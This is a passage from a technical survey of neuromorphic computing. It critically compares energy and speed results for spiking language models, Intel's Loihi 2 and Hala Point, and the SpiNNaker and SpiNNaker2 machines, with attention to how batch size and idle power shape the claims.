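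Their energy estimate is an operation count multiplied by an assumed energy per operation. They give 31.8 joules for the original 7B model and 0.67 for the spiking one, a factor of 47. Dividing the joules by the operation counts gives 4.6 picojoules per operation for the original and 0.9 for the spiking version, whereas the SpikingBrain calculation assumed 1.5 and 0.034. The two papers reach similar savings from very different assumptions, so their agreement is not independent support.

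*Large Language Models with At Most One Spike per Neuron* (Zhao, Omidi and colleagues, 2026) uses the timing of a spike to encode each number. If a neuron's time window lasts 2 milliseconds and the reference point is at 1 millisecond, a spike at 0.4 milliseconds represents 0.6 and one at 1.3 milliseconds represents −0.3. Each incoming spike pushes the receiving neuron's potential up or down from the moment it arrives, so earlier spikes have more effect.

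Unlike SpikingBrain's neurons, these literally accumulate input over time, but they reset at the end of each window, so they don't carry information from one token to the next. The sparse code adds delay, because a layer can fire only after the previous layer's window has closed. Layer normalization, a rescaling step that transformers repeat in every layer, takes seven operations in this scheme.

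Zhao and colleagues trained their networks from scratch in this form, up to a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters. They report results comparable to those of ordinary networks on language understanding and common sense, but "a clear gap remains on language modeling perplexity". They describe their energy estimate as a "spike-count proxy", not a measurement on neuromorphic hardware.

SpikeMLLM, also from 2026 and with the same lead author as the spike-driven model, extends spikes to models that take both images and text. It uses a different time scale for each kind of input. SpikingBrain 2.0 draws on this work for its bitwise code.

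The table compares the other four. The accuracy column shows how much accuracy was lost by adding spikes and rounding the weights, except for the last model, which had no non-spiking version to convert.

| Model | Largest size | Route to spikes | Accuracy lost | Basis of the energy claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpikingBrain 1.0 | 76 billion (12 billion active) | conversion with retraining | 1.2 to 1.7 points | operation count |
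| SpikingBrain 2.0 | 5 billion | conversion with retraining | 0.4 points | simulated circuit |
| Spike-driven model | 14 billion | conversion without retraining | 2.7 to 4.0 points | operation count |
| At most one spike | 1.5 billion | training from scratch | little on understanding, a clear gap in perplexity | spike count |

For SpikingBrain, the column leaves out the larger loss, which came from changing the attention layers and averaged about 8 points for version 2.0. None of the four energy claims comes from measurements on a chip. Researchers have measured a language model's energy use on Intel's Loihi 2, but that was a different model.

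## Loihi 2 and Hala Point: what Intel's neuromorphic hardware has run

Loihi 2 is an Intel research chip that processes a network's signals as they arrive and does little when there are none. Researchers have run spiking networks, a state space model and a small language model on it and measured their energy use, whereas SpikingBrain's developers estimated their model's energy use by counting operations. Loihi 2 compared well in these measurements when data arrived one item at a time, and in one such test it used about a thousandth of the energy of a small Nvidia processor. When the Nvidia processor could work on hundreds of inputs together, it used about a tenth as much energy as Loihi 2. Intel has also built Hala Point, a machine with 1,152 Loihi 2 chips, but research groups have mostly worked with between 1 and 32.

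### How a Loihi 2 chip works

A graphics processor keeps a model's weights in separate memory and must fetch them before calculating. Loihi 2 divides the network among about 120 small processors, called neuro-cores, and each core stores the weights and states of its own neurons. As Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, a core can therefore update a state while moving very little data. But each core has little memory, so a large network needs many chips.

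A Loihi 2 core simulates up to 8,192 neurons, and each neuron runs a short program that the user writes. The program can describe a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron or a linear recurrence with no threshold. Fewer neurons fit on a core when each one needs more memory.

Spikes on Loihi 2 can also carry a whole number instead of a single bit. Meyer, Weidel and colleagues (2024) use these graded spikes in *A Diagonal Structured State Space Model on Loihi 2*. A graded spike sends the number 8 in one message, while SpikingBrain's code needs several time steps. The receiving core then has to multiply that number by a weight, so graded spikes lose the saving that comes from replacing multiplication with addition. They keep the saving that comes from neurons sending nothing when their output is zero.

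If each of 1,000 neurons connects to 1,000 neurons in the next layer, a graphics processor normally does all 1,000,000 multiplications. If only 100 of the sending neurons have a nonzero output, Loihi 2 does 100,000, and if a third of the weights are also zero, it does about 67,000.

The chip's cores have no shared clock, but they wait for one another at the end of each time step of the algorithm, so each step takes as long as the busiest core needs. Meyer and colleagues therefore spread the work evenly over the cores. A layer's output reaches only the next layer in each step, so an input needs many steps to pass through a deep network.

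The user can feed the network in pipelined mode, where a new input enters at every step, or in fall-through mode, where each input waits until the previous one has left the network. One of the networks that Meyer and colleagues ran handled 83,343 inputs per second in pipelined mode, and each took 168 microseconds to get through. In fall-through mode it handled 14,705 per second, but each took only 68 microseconds, because steps are shorter when most of the network is idle. A language model can process a prompt in pipelined mode, but it has to generate text in fall-through mode, since each new token depends on the one before.

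### A state space model on one chip

The clearest measurements come from S4D, a simplified version of S4, the 2021 state space model that preceded Mamba. Meyer and colleagues trained S4D networks to read an image one pixel at a time and sort it into one of ten classes. The network for handwritten digits of 784 pixels had 67,000 parameters and occupied 31 cores of a single chip. The network for small photographs of 1,024 pixels had 265,000 parameters and occupied 111 cores.

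Loihi 2 calculates only with whole numbers, so Meyer and colleagues had to round the numbers in their trained networks. On the photographs, rounding alone cut accuracy from 86.5% to 71.7%. Further training with the rounding in place raised it to 84.1%. On the digits, the chip scored 99.2% and the original network 99.5%.

The comparison machine was a Jetson Orin Nano, an Nvidia computer for robots and other small devices that draws up to 15 watts. It can run S4D pixel by pixel, as Loihi 2 does. It can also process a whole image at once, because a linear recurrence is a weighted sum of its inputs. The table gives energy in millijoules, with Loihi 2 in pipelined mode.

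| Hardware and method | Digits, new answer after every pixel (per pixel) | Digits, one answer per image | Photographs, one answer per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loihi 2 | 0.002 | 1.8 | 10.4 |
| Jetson, pixel by pixel | 15.7 | 12,329 | 16,492 |
| Jetson, one whole image at a time | 23.0 | 23.0 | 26.9 |
| Jetson, many images together | cannot be used | 0.22 (256 images) | 0.96 (64 images) |

The "1000 times less energy" in the paper's abstract comes from running both machines on the photographs one pixel at a time, with Loihi 2 in fall-through mode. When they give one answer per image, Loihi 2 uses between a thirteenth and two-fifths of the Jetson's energy. But when it processes many images together, the Jetson uses about a tenth as much energy as Loihi 2.

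The factor of 1,000 is also partly due to poor use of the Jetson. The Jetson took 4.98 milliseconds per pixel for both networks, although one has four times as many parameters as the other, so most of that time must have gone on starting each calculation. Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that their Jetson software was not fully optimised, because Nvidia's fast library did not support the complex numbers that S4D uses, but they don't expect a better version to change the overall result.

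### Why batch size decides the comparison

Batch size is the number of inputs that a processor works on at the same time. The Jetson needed only 1.4 times as long for 256 digits as for one, and 2.4 times as much energy. Most of the cost of a single image is therefore a fixed cost, which a larger batch shares among more images:

energy per image = F / b + v

Here b is the batch size, F is the fixed cost and v is the extra cost of each image. The two measurements for the digits give F = 22.9 and v = 0.13 millijoules. By this formula, the Jetson uses less energy than Loihi 2 when it processes batches of at least 14 digits or 3 photographs. A formula fitted to two points is only a rough guide, but it suggests that the Jetson doesn't need batches of hundreds of images to use less energy.

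*A Complete Pipeline for deploying SNNs with Synaptic Delays on Loihi 2* (2025) identifies one source of the fixed overhead. On a Jetson, the software starts three small programs at every time step, and each takes around 10 microseconds to launch, however small the network is. Larger batches cut the energy per input up to 20-fold. Batching helped less for networks with synaptic delays, in which a spike arrives several steps after a neuron sends it, because the GPU must use slower memory. Delays added very little energy on Loihi 2.

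A chip can only batch inputs that have already arrived. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second needs about 8.5 seconds to supply 256 of them, and a robot cannot wait that long to avoid an obstacle. A company serving a chatbot to millions of people always has many texts to process at once. So Loihi 2's results are much more relevant to robots, sensors and hearing aids than to data centers.

Loihi 2 isn't always faster than a GPU, even with one input at a time. *Convolutional Sparse Coding via the Locally Competitive Algorithm on Loihi 2* (2026) compared the two on a method that rebuilds an image from as few basic patterns as possible. The GPU finished much sooner, but Loihi 2 used far less dynamic energy.

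Dynamic energy is what a system uses beyond its idle consumption, and leaving out the idle part can greatly change the result. *Low-Power, Neuromorphic, Acoustic Anomaly Detection for Persistent Machine Monitoring* (2026) describes a network that listens for faults in machinery. It needs 74 cores, fewer than one chip has, but the researchers ran it on a 16-chip system that drew 16.05 watts while idle. They estimate that a single chip would draw 1.78 watts while idle and 1.93 watts in total while running the network on data arriving over a network cable. A comparison of dynamic energy would count only the difference of about 0.15 watts, which is about 1% of the 16-chip system's idle power.

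### A language model without matrix multiplication

The language model on Loihi 2 comes from Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable MatMul-free Language Modeling*. "MatMul" is short for matrix multiplication, the main operation in a transformer. Their model limits the entries of its weight matrices to −1, 0 and 1, apart from a shared scaling factor. With inputs of 5, 3 and 2 and weights of 1, 0 and −1, the result is 5 − 2 = 3, which takes no multiplication. In place of attention, the model has a recurrent layer:

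h_t = f_t × h_{t−1} + (1 − f_t) × c_t

The gate f_t sets how much of the old state to keep, and c_t is the new content. The layer computes both from the current token.

Abreu and colleagues adapted the version with 370 million parameters to Loihi 2. About 35% of the model's weights are zero, and the chip can skip them. They rounded its normalization weights to 8 bits and its activations to 16. In a GPU simulation of this arithmetic, the model averaged 39.8% on six standard tests, compared with 39.6% before rounding. Rounding the activations to 8 bits instead of 16 cut the average to 35.4%.

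The model was weak to begin with. It scored 22.8% on ARC Challenge, where guessing gives about 25%, and 49.4% on a two-choice test, where guessing gives 50%. Qwen2-500M, a somewhat larger transformer from Alibaba, averaged 51.1%.

The model's neurons exchange 16-bit numbers and update a linear recurrence with no firing threshold, so it is not a spiking model in the usual sense, and its results are evidence about the hardware.

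Abreu and colleagues put each of the model's 24 blocks on its own chip in a 32-chip part of Alia Point, one of Intel's larger Loihi 2 systems. They left out the layers that turn tokens into vectors and back, which would take another seven chips, for a total of 31.

The baselines for this set-up were two transformers running on a Jetson Orin Nano, one text at a time. They were Qwen2-500M and Alireo-400M, a small Italian model with a design like Llama's. The table gives results for text generation, with the range over lengths from 500 to 16,000 tokens.

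| Model and hardware | Tokens per second | Millijoules per token |
|---|---|---|
| MatMul-free, 24 Loihi 2 chips | 41.5 | 405 |
| MatMul-free, estimate from one chip | 71.3 | 59 |
| Alireo-400M, Jetson | 12.8 to 15.2 | 719 to 1,200 |
| Qwen2-500M, Jetson | 12.6 to 15.4 | 785 to 1,200 |

Compared with the Jetson's best results, the 24 chips were 2.7 times as fast and used 1.8 times less energy. The abstract rounds these figures to "up to 3×" and "2×".

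Later papers often quote four times the speed and a tenth of the energy. Those figures come from a revised version of the paper by Zhu and colleagues, which gives 59.4 tokens per second and 70.8 millijoules per token. They made the one-chip estimate in the table 20% worse to allow for communication between chips. The estimate assumes that one chip works while the other 23 idle, and it implies a total draw of about 4.2 watts. By Abreu and colleagues' figures, the 24-chip system drew 16.8 watts, and it was 1.7 times slower than the estimate.

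Zhu and colleagues say that the energy per token stayed the same as they added chips, which is hard to reconcile with the jump from 59 to 405. Neither paper explains the difference, although they share several authors. Abreu and colleagues expect further optimisation to bring the larger system close to the estimate. Until someone measures that, the smaller saving is better supported. The longer paper also names Hala Point as the model's hardware in a caption but gives the 24 chips of Alia Point in its appendix.

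The comparison with the Jetson changes the model, the weight precision and the hardware at once. The Jetson ran transformers with 16-bit weights, while Loihi 2 ran a recurrent model whose weights can take only three values. Abreu and colleagues could not run the recurrent model on the Jetson, which does not support the software the model needs. The recurrent model runs at the same speed at every sequence length because its state has a fixed size, as it would on any hardware.

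When reading a prompt, the Loihi 2 system processed 6,632 tokens per second at 3.7 millijoules each, since all 24 chips could work at once. The best result for a transformer on the Jetson was 3,861 tokens per second at 4.4 millijoules each. The gap is smaller than the two-fold advantage Abreu and colleagues claim. For a prompt of 500 tokens, Loihi 2 produced its first word after 99 milliseconds and the Jetson after 659.

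The MatMul-free model also ran on an H100, one text at a time. It generated only 13 tokens per second and used about 10,000 millijoules per token, which is very poor for an H100. In the Mamba-3 speed tests, an H100 serving 128 texts at once with Llama-3.2-1B, a model about three times larger, generated about 14,700 tokens per second in total, or 115 per text. Even if the processor drew its full 700 watts, it used under 50 millijoules per token, about an eighth of what Loihi 2 needed. The two set-ups differ in many ways, but the calculation shows how much batching can change the result.

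Abreu and colleagues presented the work as a poster at a workshop of ICLR, a machine learning conference. They describe it as a work in progress.

### Sandia's equation solver

Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research center, uses Loihi 2 to solve systems of linear equations, a task that involves no learning. Such systems arise, for example, when engineers calculate how heat spreads through a metal part. They divide the part into a mesh of small pieces and write one equation for each point of the mesh, involving only that point and its neighbors. Together the equations form a linear system, A x = b, where x holds the unknown temperatures, A describes how the points affect each other and b describes the sources of heat. Large simulations have millions or billions of unknowns.

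Theilman and Aimone (2025), in *Solving Sparse Finite Element Problems on Neuromorphic Hardware*, turn this system into a spiking network. Each mesh point gets 8 or 16 neurons. A sets the weights between neurons, and b sets a constant input to each neuron. Half of the neurons at a point push its value up when they spike, and the other half push it down. Each spike adds a small pulse that fades with time, and the sum of the pulses is the current estimate. The network settles into a firing pattern whose estimates solve the equations. If the user changes b, the network moves to the new solution by itself.

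Theilman and Aimone adapted a network design from neuroscience that, used directly, settled on slightly wrong answers. A heater has the same problem if its output depends only on how far the room is below the target temperature. It can never quite reach the target, because there it would switch off. The usual remedy is to add a second term to the output that grows for as long as any error remains. Theilman and Aimone gave each neuron an extra variable that does this.

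The timing of the spikes matters in this network, unlike in SpikingBrain. In simulations of the network, averaging over four times as many steps cut the error to a quarter, whereas it would only have halved the error if the spikes were random noise around the right answer.

Theilman and Aimone solved an equation for a disk on one Loihi 2 chip, using meshes of 103 to 967 points. The chip's answers differed from those of a conventional solver by about 4% on average and 8% at most. The researchers attributed the difference to rounding, since simulations of the same network with higher-precision numbers came much closer to the solver's answers. With 16 neurons per point, the network did not settle reliably on the smallest meshes.

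A new solution took at most about 80 millijoules and 30 milliseconds. These figures cover only the difference between a network moving to a new solution and one that has already settled, so they leave out the energy the chip uses in both states. Conventional methods on an ordinary processor are faster, one common method by 10 to 20 times. Theilman and Aimone estimate that Loihi 2 still uses much less energy, but they did not profile the conventional solvers in detail.

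They also spread larger meshes, such as one with 10,123 points, over 32 chips. Doubling the number of cores almost halved the running time up to several hundred cores, beyond which communication took up most of the time. They solved harder problems, including the sagging of a three-dimensional object under its own weight, only by simulating the network on ordinary processors. The method's main attraction is that engineers can export a problem from their usual software and run it without training anything, but the evidence that it saves energy is still weak.

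Simulating a nervous system is closer to the chip's intended use. *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (2026) models part of the nervous system of a millimetre-long worm. Loihi 2 ran the smallest version of the model 514 times as fast as NEURON, a standard simulator, did on a Jetson. It ran the largest version 1,211 times as fast and used less than a thousandth of the energy. Most of the energy saving came from finishing sooner, because Loihi 2 drew only modestly less power than the Jetson.

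### Learning on the chip

Loihi 2 can run local learning rules, so each core can change its own weights while the network works.

In *All On-Board* (2026), a network learned to balance a pole on a moving cart, a standard beginner's task in reinforcement learning. The network and the simulated cart both ran on Loihi 2. The method, Q-learning, estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring. After every move, it shifts that estimate towards the reward just received plus its estimate for the new situation. During training, Loihi 2 drew about 600 times less power than an ordinary processor and made each weight update 2.8 times faster, which reduced energy use more than 1,000-fold.

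The researchers did not compare Loihi 2 directly with a GPU, because existing software could not reproduce the chip's whole-number arithmetic or run the cart in the same way. Standard software on an Nvidia V100S took about ten times as long as Loihi 2 and used about a thousand times as much energy. But one small cart leaves almost all of a V100S unused, so this is again a comparison at batch size 1.

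*Online Continual Learning on Intel Loihi 2* (2025) addresses a harder problem, continual learning, in which a network has to learn from a stream of examples without losing what it learned before. Examples arrive one at a time, so a batch size of 1 is part of the task and the comparison with a GPU is fair. The spiking network ran on one Loihi 2 chip and beat a Jetson Orin Nano on speed and energy, whether the Jetson used 32-bit or 16-bit numbers. The researchers could not test the Jetson with 8-bit numbers, which Loihi 2 uses, because the learning step doesn't work in that format on the GPU. They counted only dynamic energy on both machines and excluded the movement of data in and out.

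Both are small networks. Intel has suggested that language models could one day learn continuously on such hardware and so avoid expensive retraining. The language model run on Loihi 2 was trained on H100s and did not learn while it ran.

### Hala Point's capacity and what has run on it

Intel announced Hala Point in April 2024 and installed it at Sandia, which has since also received a SpiNNaker2 machine. Hala Point is about the size of a microwave oven.

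| Property | Hala Point |
|---|---|
| Loihi 2 chips | 1,152 |
| Neuro-cores | 140,544 |
| Neurons | up to 1.15 billion |
| Synapses (connections) | up to 128 billion |
| Conventional processors for supporting tasks | over 2,300 |
| Maximum power | 2,600 watts |

Hala Point's neuron count is a maximum, equal to its number of cores multiplied by 8,192, the most neurons a core can hold. Networks with more complex neurons fit fewer on each core. Intel compares the total to an owl's brain but says the machine is not meant for modelling brains.

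Intel also reports that Hala Point performs 20 quadrillion operations per second, and more than 15 trillion per second per watt, which it says rivals or exceeds GPUs. According to the small print, the test fed random noise to a network of 14,784 layers with 2,048 neurons each. Intel had removed 90% of the connections and kept only 10% of the neurons active. The network has about 30 million neurons, or 3% of the machine's limit, and about 6 billion remaining connections, or 5% of the limit.

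Hala Point's figure of 20 quadrillion operations per second probably includes many that the machine skipped. Intel gives a separate limit of about 380 trillion synapses per second, only a fiftieth as many. With a tenth of the possible connections and a tenth of the neurons active, an ordinary network would do about 100 operations for each one Hala Point carries out. Counting the skipped operations is reasonable if a useful network can be that sparse without losing accuracy, but a benchmark run on noise cannot test that.

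The research experiments used much less hardware:

| Workload | Hardware used | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Intel's efficiency test | Hala Point | 30 million neurons, random input |
| Equation solver | up to 32 chips | 10,123 mesh points |
| MatMul-free language model | 24 chips | 370 million parameters, embedding layers left out |
| Acoustic fault detector | 74 cores of a 16-chip system | one small network |
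| S4D | up to 111 cores of one chip | 265,000 parameters |
| Continual learning | one chip | one small network |

These results give a rough estimate of what Hala Point could hold. The model with 370 million parameters used 31 chips, or about 12 million parameters per chip. At that density, the whole machine would hold a model of about 14 billion parameters, and Kimi K3 would need about 200 Hala Points. The equation solver's scaling tests put 32 mesh points on each core, so the full machine could hold about 4.5 million mesh points. That is enough for some engineering work, but the biggest simulations are hundreds of times larger.

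### Darwin Monkey and the Loihi 3 claim

Hala Point is no longer the largest neuromorphic machine by number of neurons. In August 2025, Zhejiang University in China announced Darwin Monkey, which has 960 of the university's own Darwin 3 chips, more than 2 billion neurons and a typical power draw of about 2,000 watts. It has nearly twice as many neurons as Hala Point but, with more than 100 billion synapses, no clear lead in connections. The university said that the machine had run a language model from DeepSeek on reasoning, writing and mathematics, and simulated the brains of several animals, from a roundworm to a macaque, in varying detail. If so, it has run more ambitious programs than anyone has reported for Hala Point. But the announcement is weaker evidence than the Loihi 2 papers, which give measured times and energy against a named baseline.

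The reported release of a successor, Loihi 3, in January 2026 is unconfirmed and probably did not happen. The claim comes from TokenRing AI news releases, and Intel's own material does not support it. On 14 July 2026, Intel's neuromorphic research page, *Neuromorphic Computing and Engineering, Next Wave of AI Capabilities*, listed Loihi 2, Hala Point and an eight-chip board called Kapoho Point. The page was partly out of date, since it still called Hala Point the world's largest neuromorphic system nearly a year after the larger Darwin Monkey appeared. But the fault detector, the pole-balancing network and the worm simulation, which date from August to October 2026, all ran on Loihi 2.

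## SpiNNaker and SpiNNaker2: brain simulation and machine learning on many small processors

SpiNNaker, a machine at the University of Manchester, simulates neurons with ordinary programs running on a million small processor cores. Its successor, SpiNNaker2, has more cores on each chip and extra circuits for the arithmetic of ordinary neural networks. Its developers say the largest SpiNNaker2 machine, in Dresden, could simulate up to 5 billion neurons in real time. The published experiments are far smaller. The best-documented simulation on the first-generation hardware had 77,169 neurons, and the main results for SpiNNaker2 come from single chips.

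### Neurons as programs

Loihi 2 has dedicated circuits for handling spikes and connections. SpiNNaker has none. Each core is a low-power Arm processor, similar to those in small household devices, and runs a program written in C. The program keeps the state of a group of neurons in the core's own memory and works in short time steps:

1. A timer wakes the core, typically once for every millisecond of simulated time.
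2. The core updates the potential of each of its neurons, for example with the leaky integrate-and-fire equation.
3. If a neuron reaches its threshold, the core sends out a packet of 40 bits, most of which identify the neuron.
4. Routers on the chips along the way copy the packet wherever its route branches, until it has reached every core with connected neurons.
5. Each receiving core looks up the weights and delays of those connections and adds the weights to its neurons' inputs for a later step.

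A core sleeps when it has no work. The packets can be tiny because a spike conveys only which neuron fired and when. Ordinary computers handle large numbers of tiny messages badly, so communication uses most of the resources needed to simulate large spiking networks on them, according to Rhodes, Peres and colleagues in *Real-Time Cortical Simulation on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2019).

Neurons simulated in software take up more chip area than neurons built into circuitry. *The SpiNNaker2 chip* (Scholze, Partzsch and colleagues, 2026) lists a capacity of 150,000 neurons for the 102-square-millimetre SpiNNaker2 and about a million for the 60-square-millimetre Loihi 2. Part of the gap comes from Loihi 2's newer manufacturing process. But a SpiNNaker core can run any neuron model or learning rule that fits in its memory, as well as programs that have nothing to do with neurons.

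### One square millimetre of cortex in real time

*SpiNNaker 2* (Mayr, Höppner and Furber, 2019) puts the capacity of the million-core Manchester machine at about 1% of the human brain, on the order of a billion neurons, or a thousand per core. The standard test of such hardware is a much smaller model, published by Potjans and Diesmann in 2014, of the neurons beneath one square millimetre of sensory cortex. It has 77,169 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons in eight groups, one excitatory and one inhibitory in each of four layers. About 300 million synapses connect them, or roughly 3,900 per neuron. The model receives background input that stands in for the rest of the brain, and it performs no task.

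The first attempt to run the cortical microcircuit model on SpiNNaker, in 2018, was 20 times slower than real time. Rhodes and colleagues reached real time on the same kind of hardware by dividing the work differently. In the earlier version, each core did all the work for its 80 neurons, and bursts of incoming spikes overwhelmed it. In the new version, one core updates 64 neurons, two others process incoming excitatory spikes and a fourth processes inhibitory ones. When the background input is random, a fifth core generates it.

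Each time step covered a tenth of a millisecond of brain activity, and the cores had to compute it in the same time. The simulation therefore ran in real time, both in ten-second runs and in longer tests of 12 hours. If a core couldn't process all its spikes before the end of a step, it discarded the rest. This lost 0.8% of the network's synaptic events with random background input and 3.0% with constant input. The firing rates, the irregularity of the spikes and the correlations between neurons still agreed well with those from NEST, a widely used simulator for conventional computers.

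The run with constant input used 4,840 cores. At that density, a million cores would hold about 16 million neurons, around a sixtieth of the nominal billion. Rhodes and colleagues explain that the model has about ten times as many synapses per neuron as SpiNNaker's designers had assumed and needs time steps a tenth as long. The 12 boards in use, with their cooling and power supplies, drew about 550 watts, three-quarters of which they also drew when idle. The entire human cerebral cortex uses about 12 watts.

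Rhodes and colleagues were the first to run the model in real time, but conventional hardware soon caught up. The table shows selected results from *Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025). Rhodes and Steve Furber, who led the SpiNNaker project, are among its co-authors. A synaptic event is one spike arriving at one synapse.

| Year | Hardware | Seconds to simulate one second | Microjoules per synaptic event |
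|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 12 conventional servers | 2.5 | 9.9 |
| 2018 | SpiNNaker, 6 boards | 20 | 4.4 |
| 2018 | One Nvidia V100 | 1.8 | 0.47 |
| 2019 | SpiNNaker, 12 boards | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| 2022 | One conventional server | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 2023 | One Nvidia RTX 4090 | 0.27 | 0.074 |
| 2023 | 35 reconfigurable chips (FPGAs) | 0.05 | 0.048 |

By 2023 a single gaming graphics card, the RTX 4090, ran the model nearly four times faster than real time, with about an eighth of SpiNNaker's energy. SpiNNaker's chips are made with a 130-nanometre process and the RTX 4090 with a 5-nanometre one, so the difference reflects the age of the hardware more than its design. The fastest system in the table, built from reconfigurable chips, also used a design specialised for spiking networks.

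The model is also small enough to fit on one graphics card, which avoids the traffic between processors that SpiNNaker's routers are designed to handle. A network many times larger would need many cards or servers, and Rhodes and colleagues expect conventional systems to struggle at that size. The results in the table cannot test that expectation, but they show that a cortical model of this size no longer needs a supercomputer.

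### SpiNNaker2 in Dresden, Sandia, Leipzig and Jülich

Dresden University of Technology and the University of Manchester developed SpiNNaker2 together. Each chip has 152 cores, compared with 18 in the first generation, and each core has 128 kilobytes of memory. The cores also contain accelerators, which are circuits that do one kind of calculation quickly. The most important one multiplies matrices of 8-bit or 16-bit whole numbers. Others compute exponentials, logarithms and random numbers.

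A core can also switch between two combinations of voltage and clock speed. Scholze and colleagues tested this on a spiking network of 7,859 neurons that recognises hand gestures. Cores ran at the higher speed only when many spikes arrived. This cut energy use by 28%, and the network still ran in real time.

Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia Deploys SpiNNaker2 Neuromorphic System* (2025) gives 153 cores per chip. The extra one is probably the management processor that each chip uses for startup and background tasks.

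Dresden's machine went into operation in April 2025 with 35,000 chips and over five million cores, according to TU Dresden's *Milestone for energy-efficient AI systems* (2025). That is half the size of the planned full-scale system described in *Contemporary implementations of spiking bio-inspired neural networks* (2024). The figure of 5 billion neurons comes from a conference talk abstract, *The SpiNNaker2 neuromorphic system for large-scale brain simulation and energy-efficient AI* (Vogginger, 2025). It is a design capacity, since it matches the number of chips multiplied by 150,000 neurons each.

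No simulation close to that size has appeared in the Dresden group's main publications. *SpiNNaker2* (Gonzalez, Huang and colleagues, early 2024) showed examples on single chips and described larger applications as planned. In July 2026, Scholze and colleagues still reported single-chip results and said software for large-scale use of the Dresden machine was under development. Their software for spiking networks could not yet use the memory outside the chip.

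Sandia's machine, Braunfels, has 24 boards of 48 chips, the same total number of chips as Hala Point. The Next Platform's *Sandia Deploys SpiNNaker2 Neuromorphic System* gives Braunfels's capacity as about 175 million neurons, less than a sixth of Hala Point's. The US nuclear weapons programme funds the work. Sandia National Laboratories' *Neuromorphic computing for nuclear deterrence solutions* lists uses that researchers hope to explore, including optimisation, simulations based on random walks and analysing sensor data. Sandia's notices contain no measurements.

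A machine in Leipzig is intended for drug discovery. Hector Gonzalez, who heads SpiNNcloud, the Dresden spin-off that sells the systems, described the general approach to The Next Platform. Each core runs its own small non-spiking network, and the networks match molecules against one another and against databases of patient profiles. One such network would leave a graphics processor mostly idle, but a machine with hundreds of thousands of cores can run many at once. The approach suits independent cores but doesn't simulate a brain. Gonzalez gave no figures for speed or for drug candidates found.

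The company has since changed its name to Sparxity, and in October 2026 it announced a system called JUBIS at the Jülich Supercomputing Centre. Sparxity (2026) says JUBIS "is designed to deliver" sparse solvers that run ten times faster and an 18-fold energy saving on event-based machine learning. The announcement includes no test results from the installed system, though the 18-fold figure matches the result of an earlier experiment on a small language model.

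### An event-based recurrent language model

Nazeer, Schöne and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling on a SpiNNaker2 Neuromorphic Chip*, describe their work as the first language model on a neuromorphic device. It came before the MatMul-free model on Loihi 2. The network is a variant of the gated recurrent unit, a simpler relative of the LSTM with two gates. Each unit follows two rules:

y_t = c_t if c_t ≥ threshold, otherwise 0

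c_t = u_t × z_t + (1 − u_t) × c_{t−1} − s_t

Here c_t is the unit's state and y_t is what it sends to the other units. The gate u_t sets how much of the old state the new content z_t replaces. The last term, s_t, equals the threshold if the unit has just sent a signal and is zero if it hasn't. With a threshold of 1, a unit whose state is 1.14 sends 1.14 and then has 1 subtracted from its state, while a unit at 0.6 sends nothing and keeps its state.

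Each unit carries its state over from one word to the next, unlike SpikingBrain's neurons. The units send numbers, like the graded spikes on Loihi 2, so the only saving comes from units that stay silent. The gates depend on what the units sent at the previous step, so training has to go through the sequence one step at a time, as with an LSTM.

The model has three layers, with 1,350, 1,350 and 750 units. With all its connections it would have about 24 million weights, but Nazeer and colleagues used a version with 95% of them removed, and the remaining 1.2 million or so fit in the memory of 150 cores. On WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia articles, the model had a perplexity of 81.4, about the same as an LSTM's. It predicts whole words, so this figure is not comparable with the perplexities of around 10 in the Mamba-3 tests. It is still a very weak model by current standards, with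 about a three-hundredth as many weights as the one on Loihi 2.

Nazeer and colleagues ran the same network on one SpiNNaker2 chip and on an Nvidia A100, one text at a time:

| | Nvidia A100 | SpiNNaker2 |
|---|---|---|
| Power (watts) | 60 | 0.39 |
| Time (milliseconds) | 19.9 | 170 |
| Energy (joules) | 1.19 | 0.065 |

SpiNNaker2 ran the language model with 18 times less energy than the A100 but took 8.6 times as long. The energy advantage again depends on batch size. On a gesture-recognition task, a similar network used 0.023 joules per example on SpiNNaker2, whether it received one example or six. The A100 used 0.067 joules for a single example but only 0.011 joules each for six, because it processed six in about the same time as one. If the language model behaved the same way, the A100 would use less energy per text than SpiNNaker2 once it handled 19 or more together. Nazeer and colleagues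 could not test this because the model left no room in the chip's memory for a second text.

The Next Platform reports that SpiNNcloud advertised SpiNNaker2 as 18 times more efficient than the graphics processors behind many AI systems. That figure probably comes from this experiment, in which case it applies to one small network serving one user on an oversized processor.

Nazeer and colleagues said the obvious next step was to spread larger models over several chips. In 2026, Scholze and colleagues still gave the 2023 network as their example of a complete language model on the chip, though they also tested single layers from OPT, a transformer. The table shows the energy one layer uses in millijoules, including while loading data.

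| Layer and input | SpiNNaker2 | Jetson Orin Nano | Nvidia A100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small layer, one vector | 0.064 | 1.02 | 1.33 |
| Larger layer, one vector | 0.76 | 1.49 | 2.65 |
| Small layer, 512 vectors | 2.43 | 1.17 | 1.59 |
| Larger layer, 512 vectors | 17.1 | 8.00 | 4.18 |

A transformer processes one vector when it writes a token and many at once when it reads a prompt. SpiNNaker2 does well on the first task, but the ratios in the first two rows are uncertain because the software forced Scholze and colleagues to use batches of 17 on the A100 and 4 on SpiNNaker2. With 512 vectors, the A100 used a quarter as much energy as SpiNNaker2 for the larger layer and was about 700 times faster.

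Memory causes most of the delay. If a layer's data is already on the chip, SpiNNaker2 does about as many operations per joule as the Jetson. But the chip holds under 20 megabytes, and larger data has to come through a slow connection to external memory. The on-chip memory of all 35,000 Dresden chips adds up to about 0.7 terabytes, half of what Kimi K3's weights need.

### Learning and control on SpiNNaker2

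Because the cores run ordinary programs, researchers can also train networks on the chip with rules that other neuromorphic hardware doesn't support. One example is EventProp, a form of backpropagation that sends error signals backwards only where spikes occurred. SpiNNaker2 packets can carry up to 128 bits of extra data, enough to hold the error signals. According to Scholze and colleagues, a training step used 31% as much energy as on an Nvidia RTX 4070.

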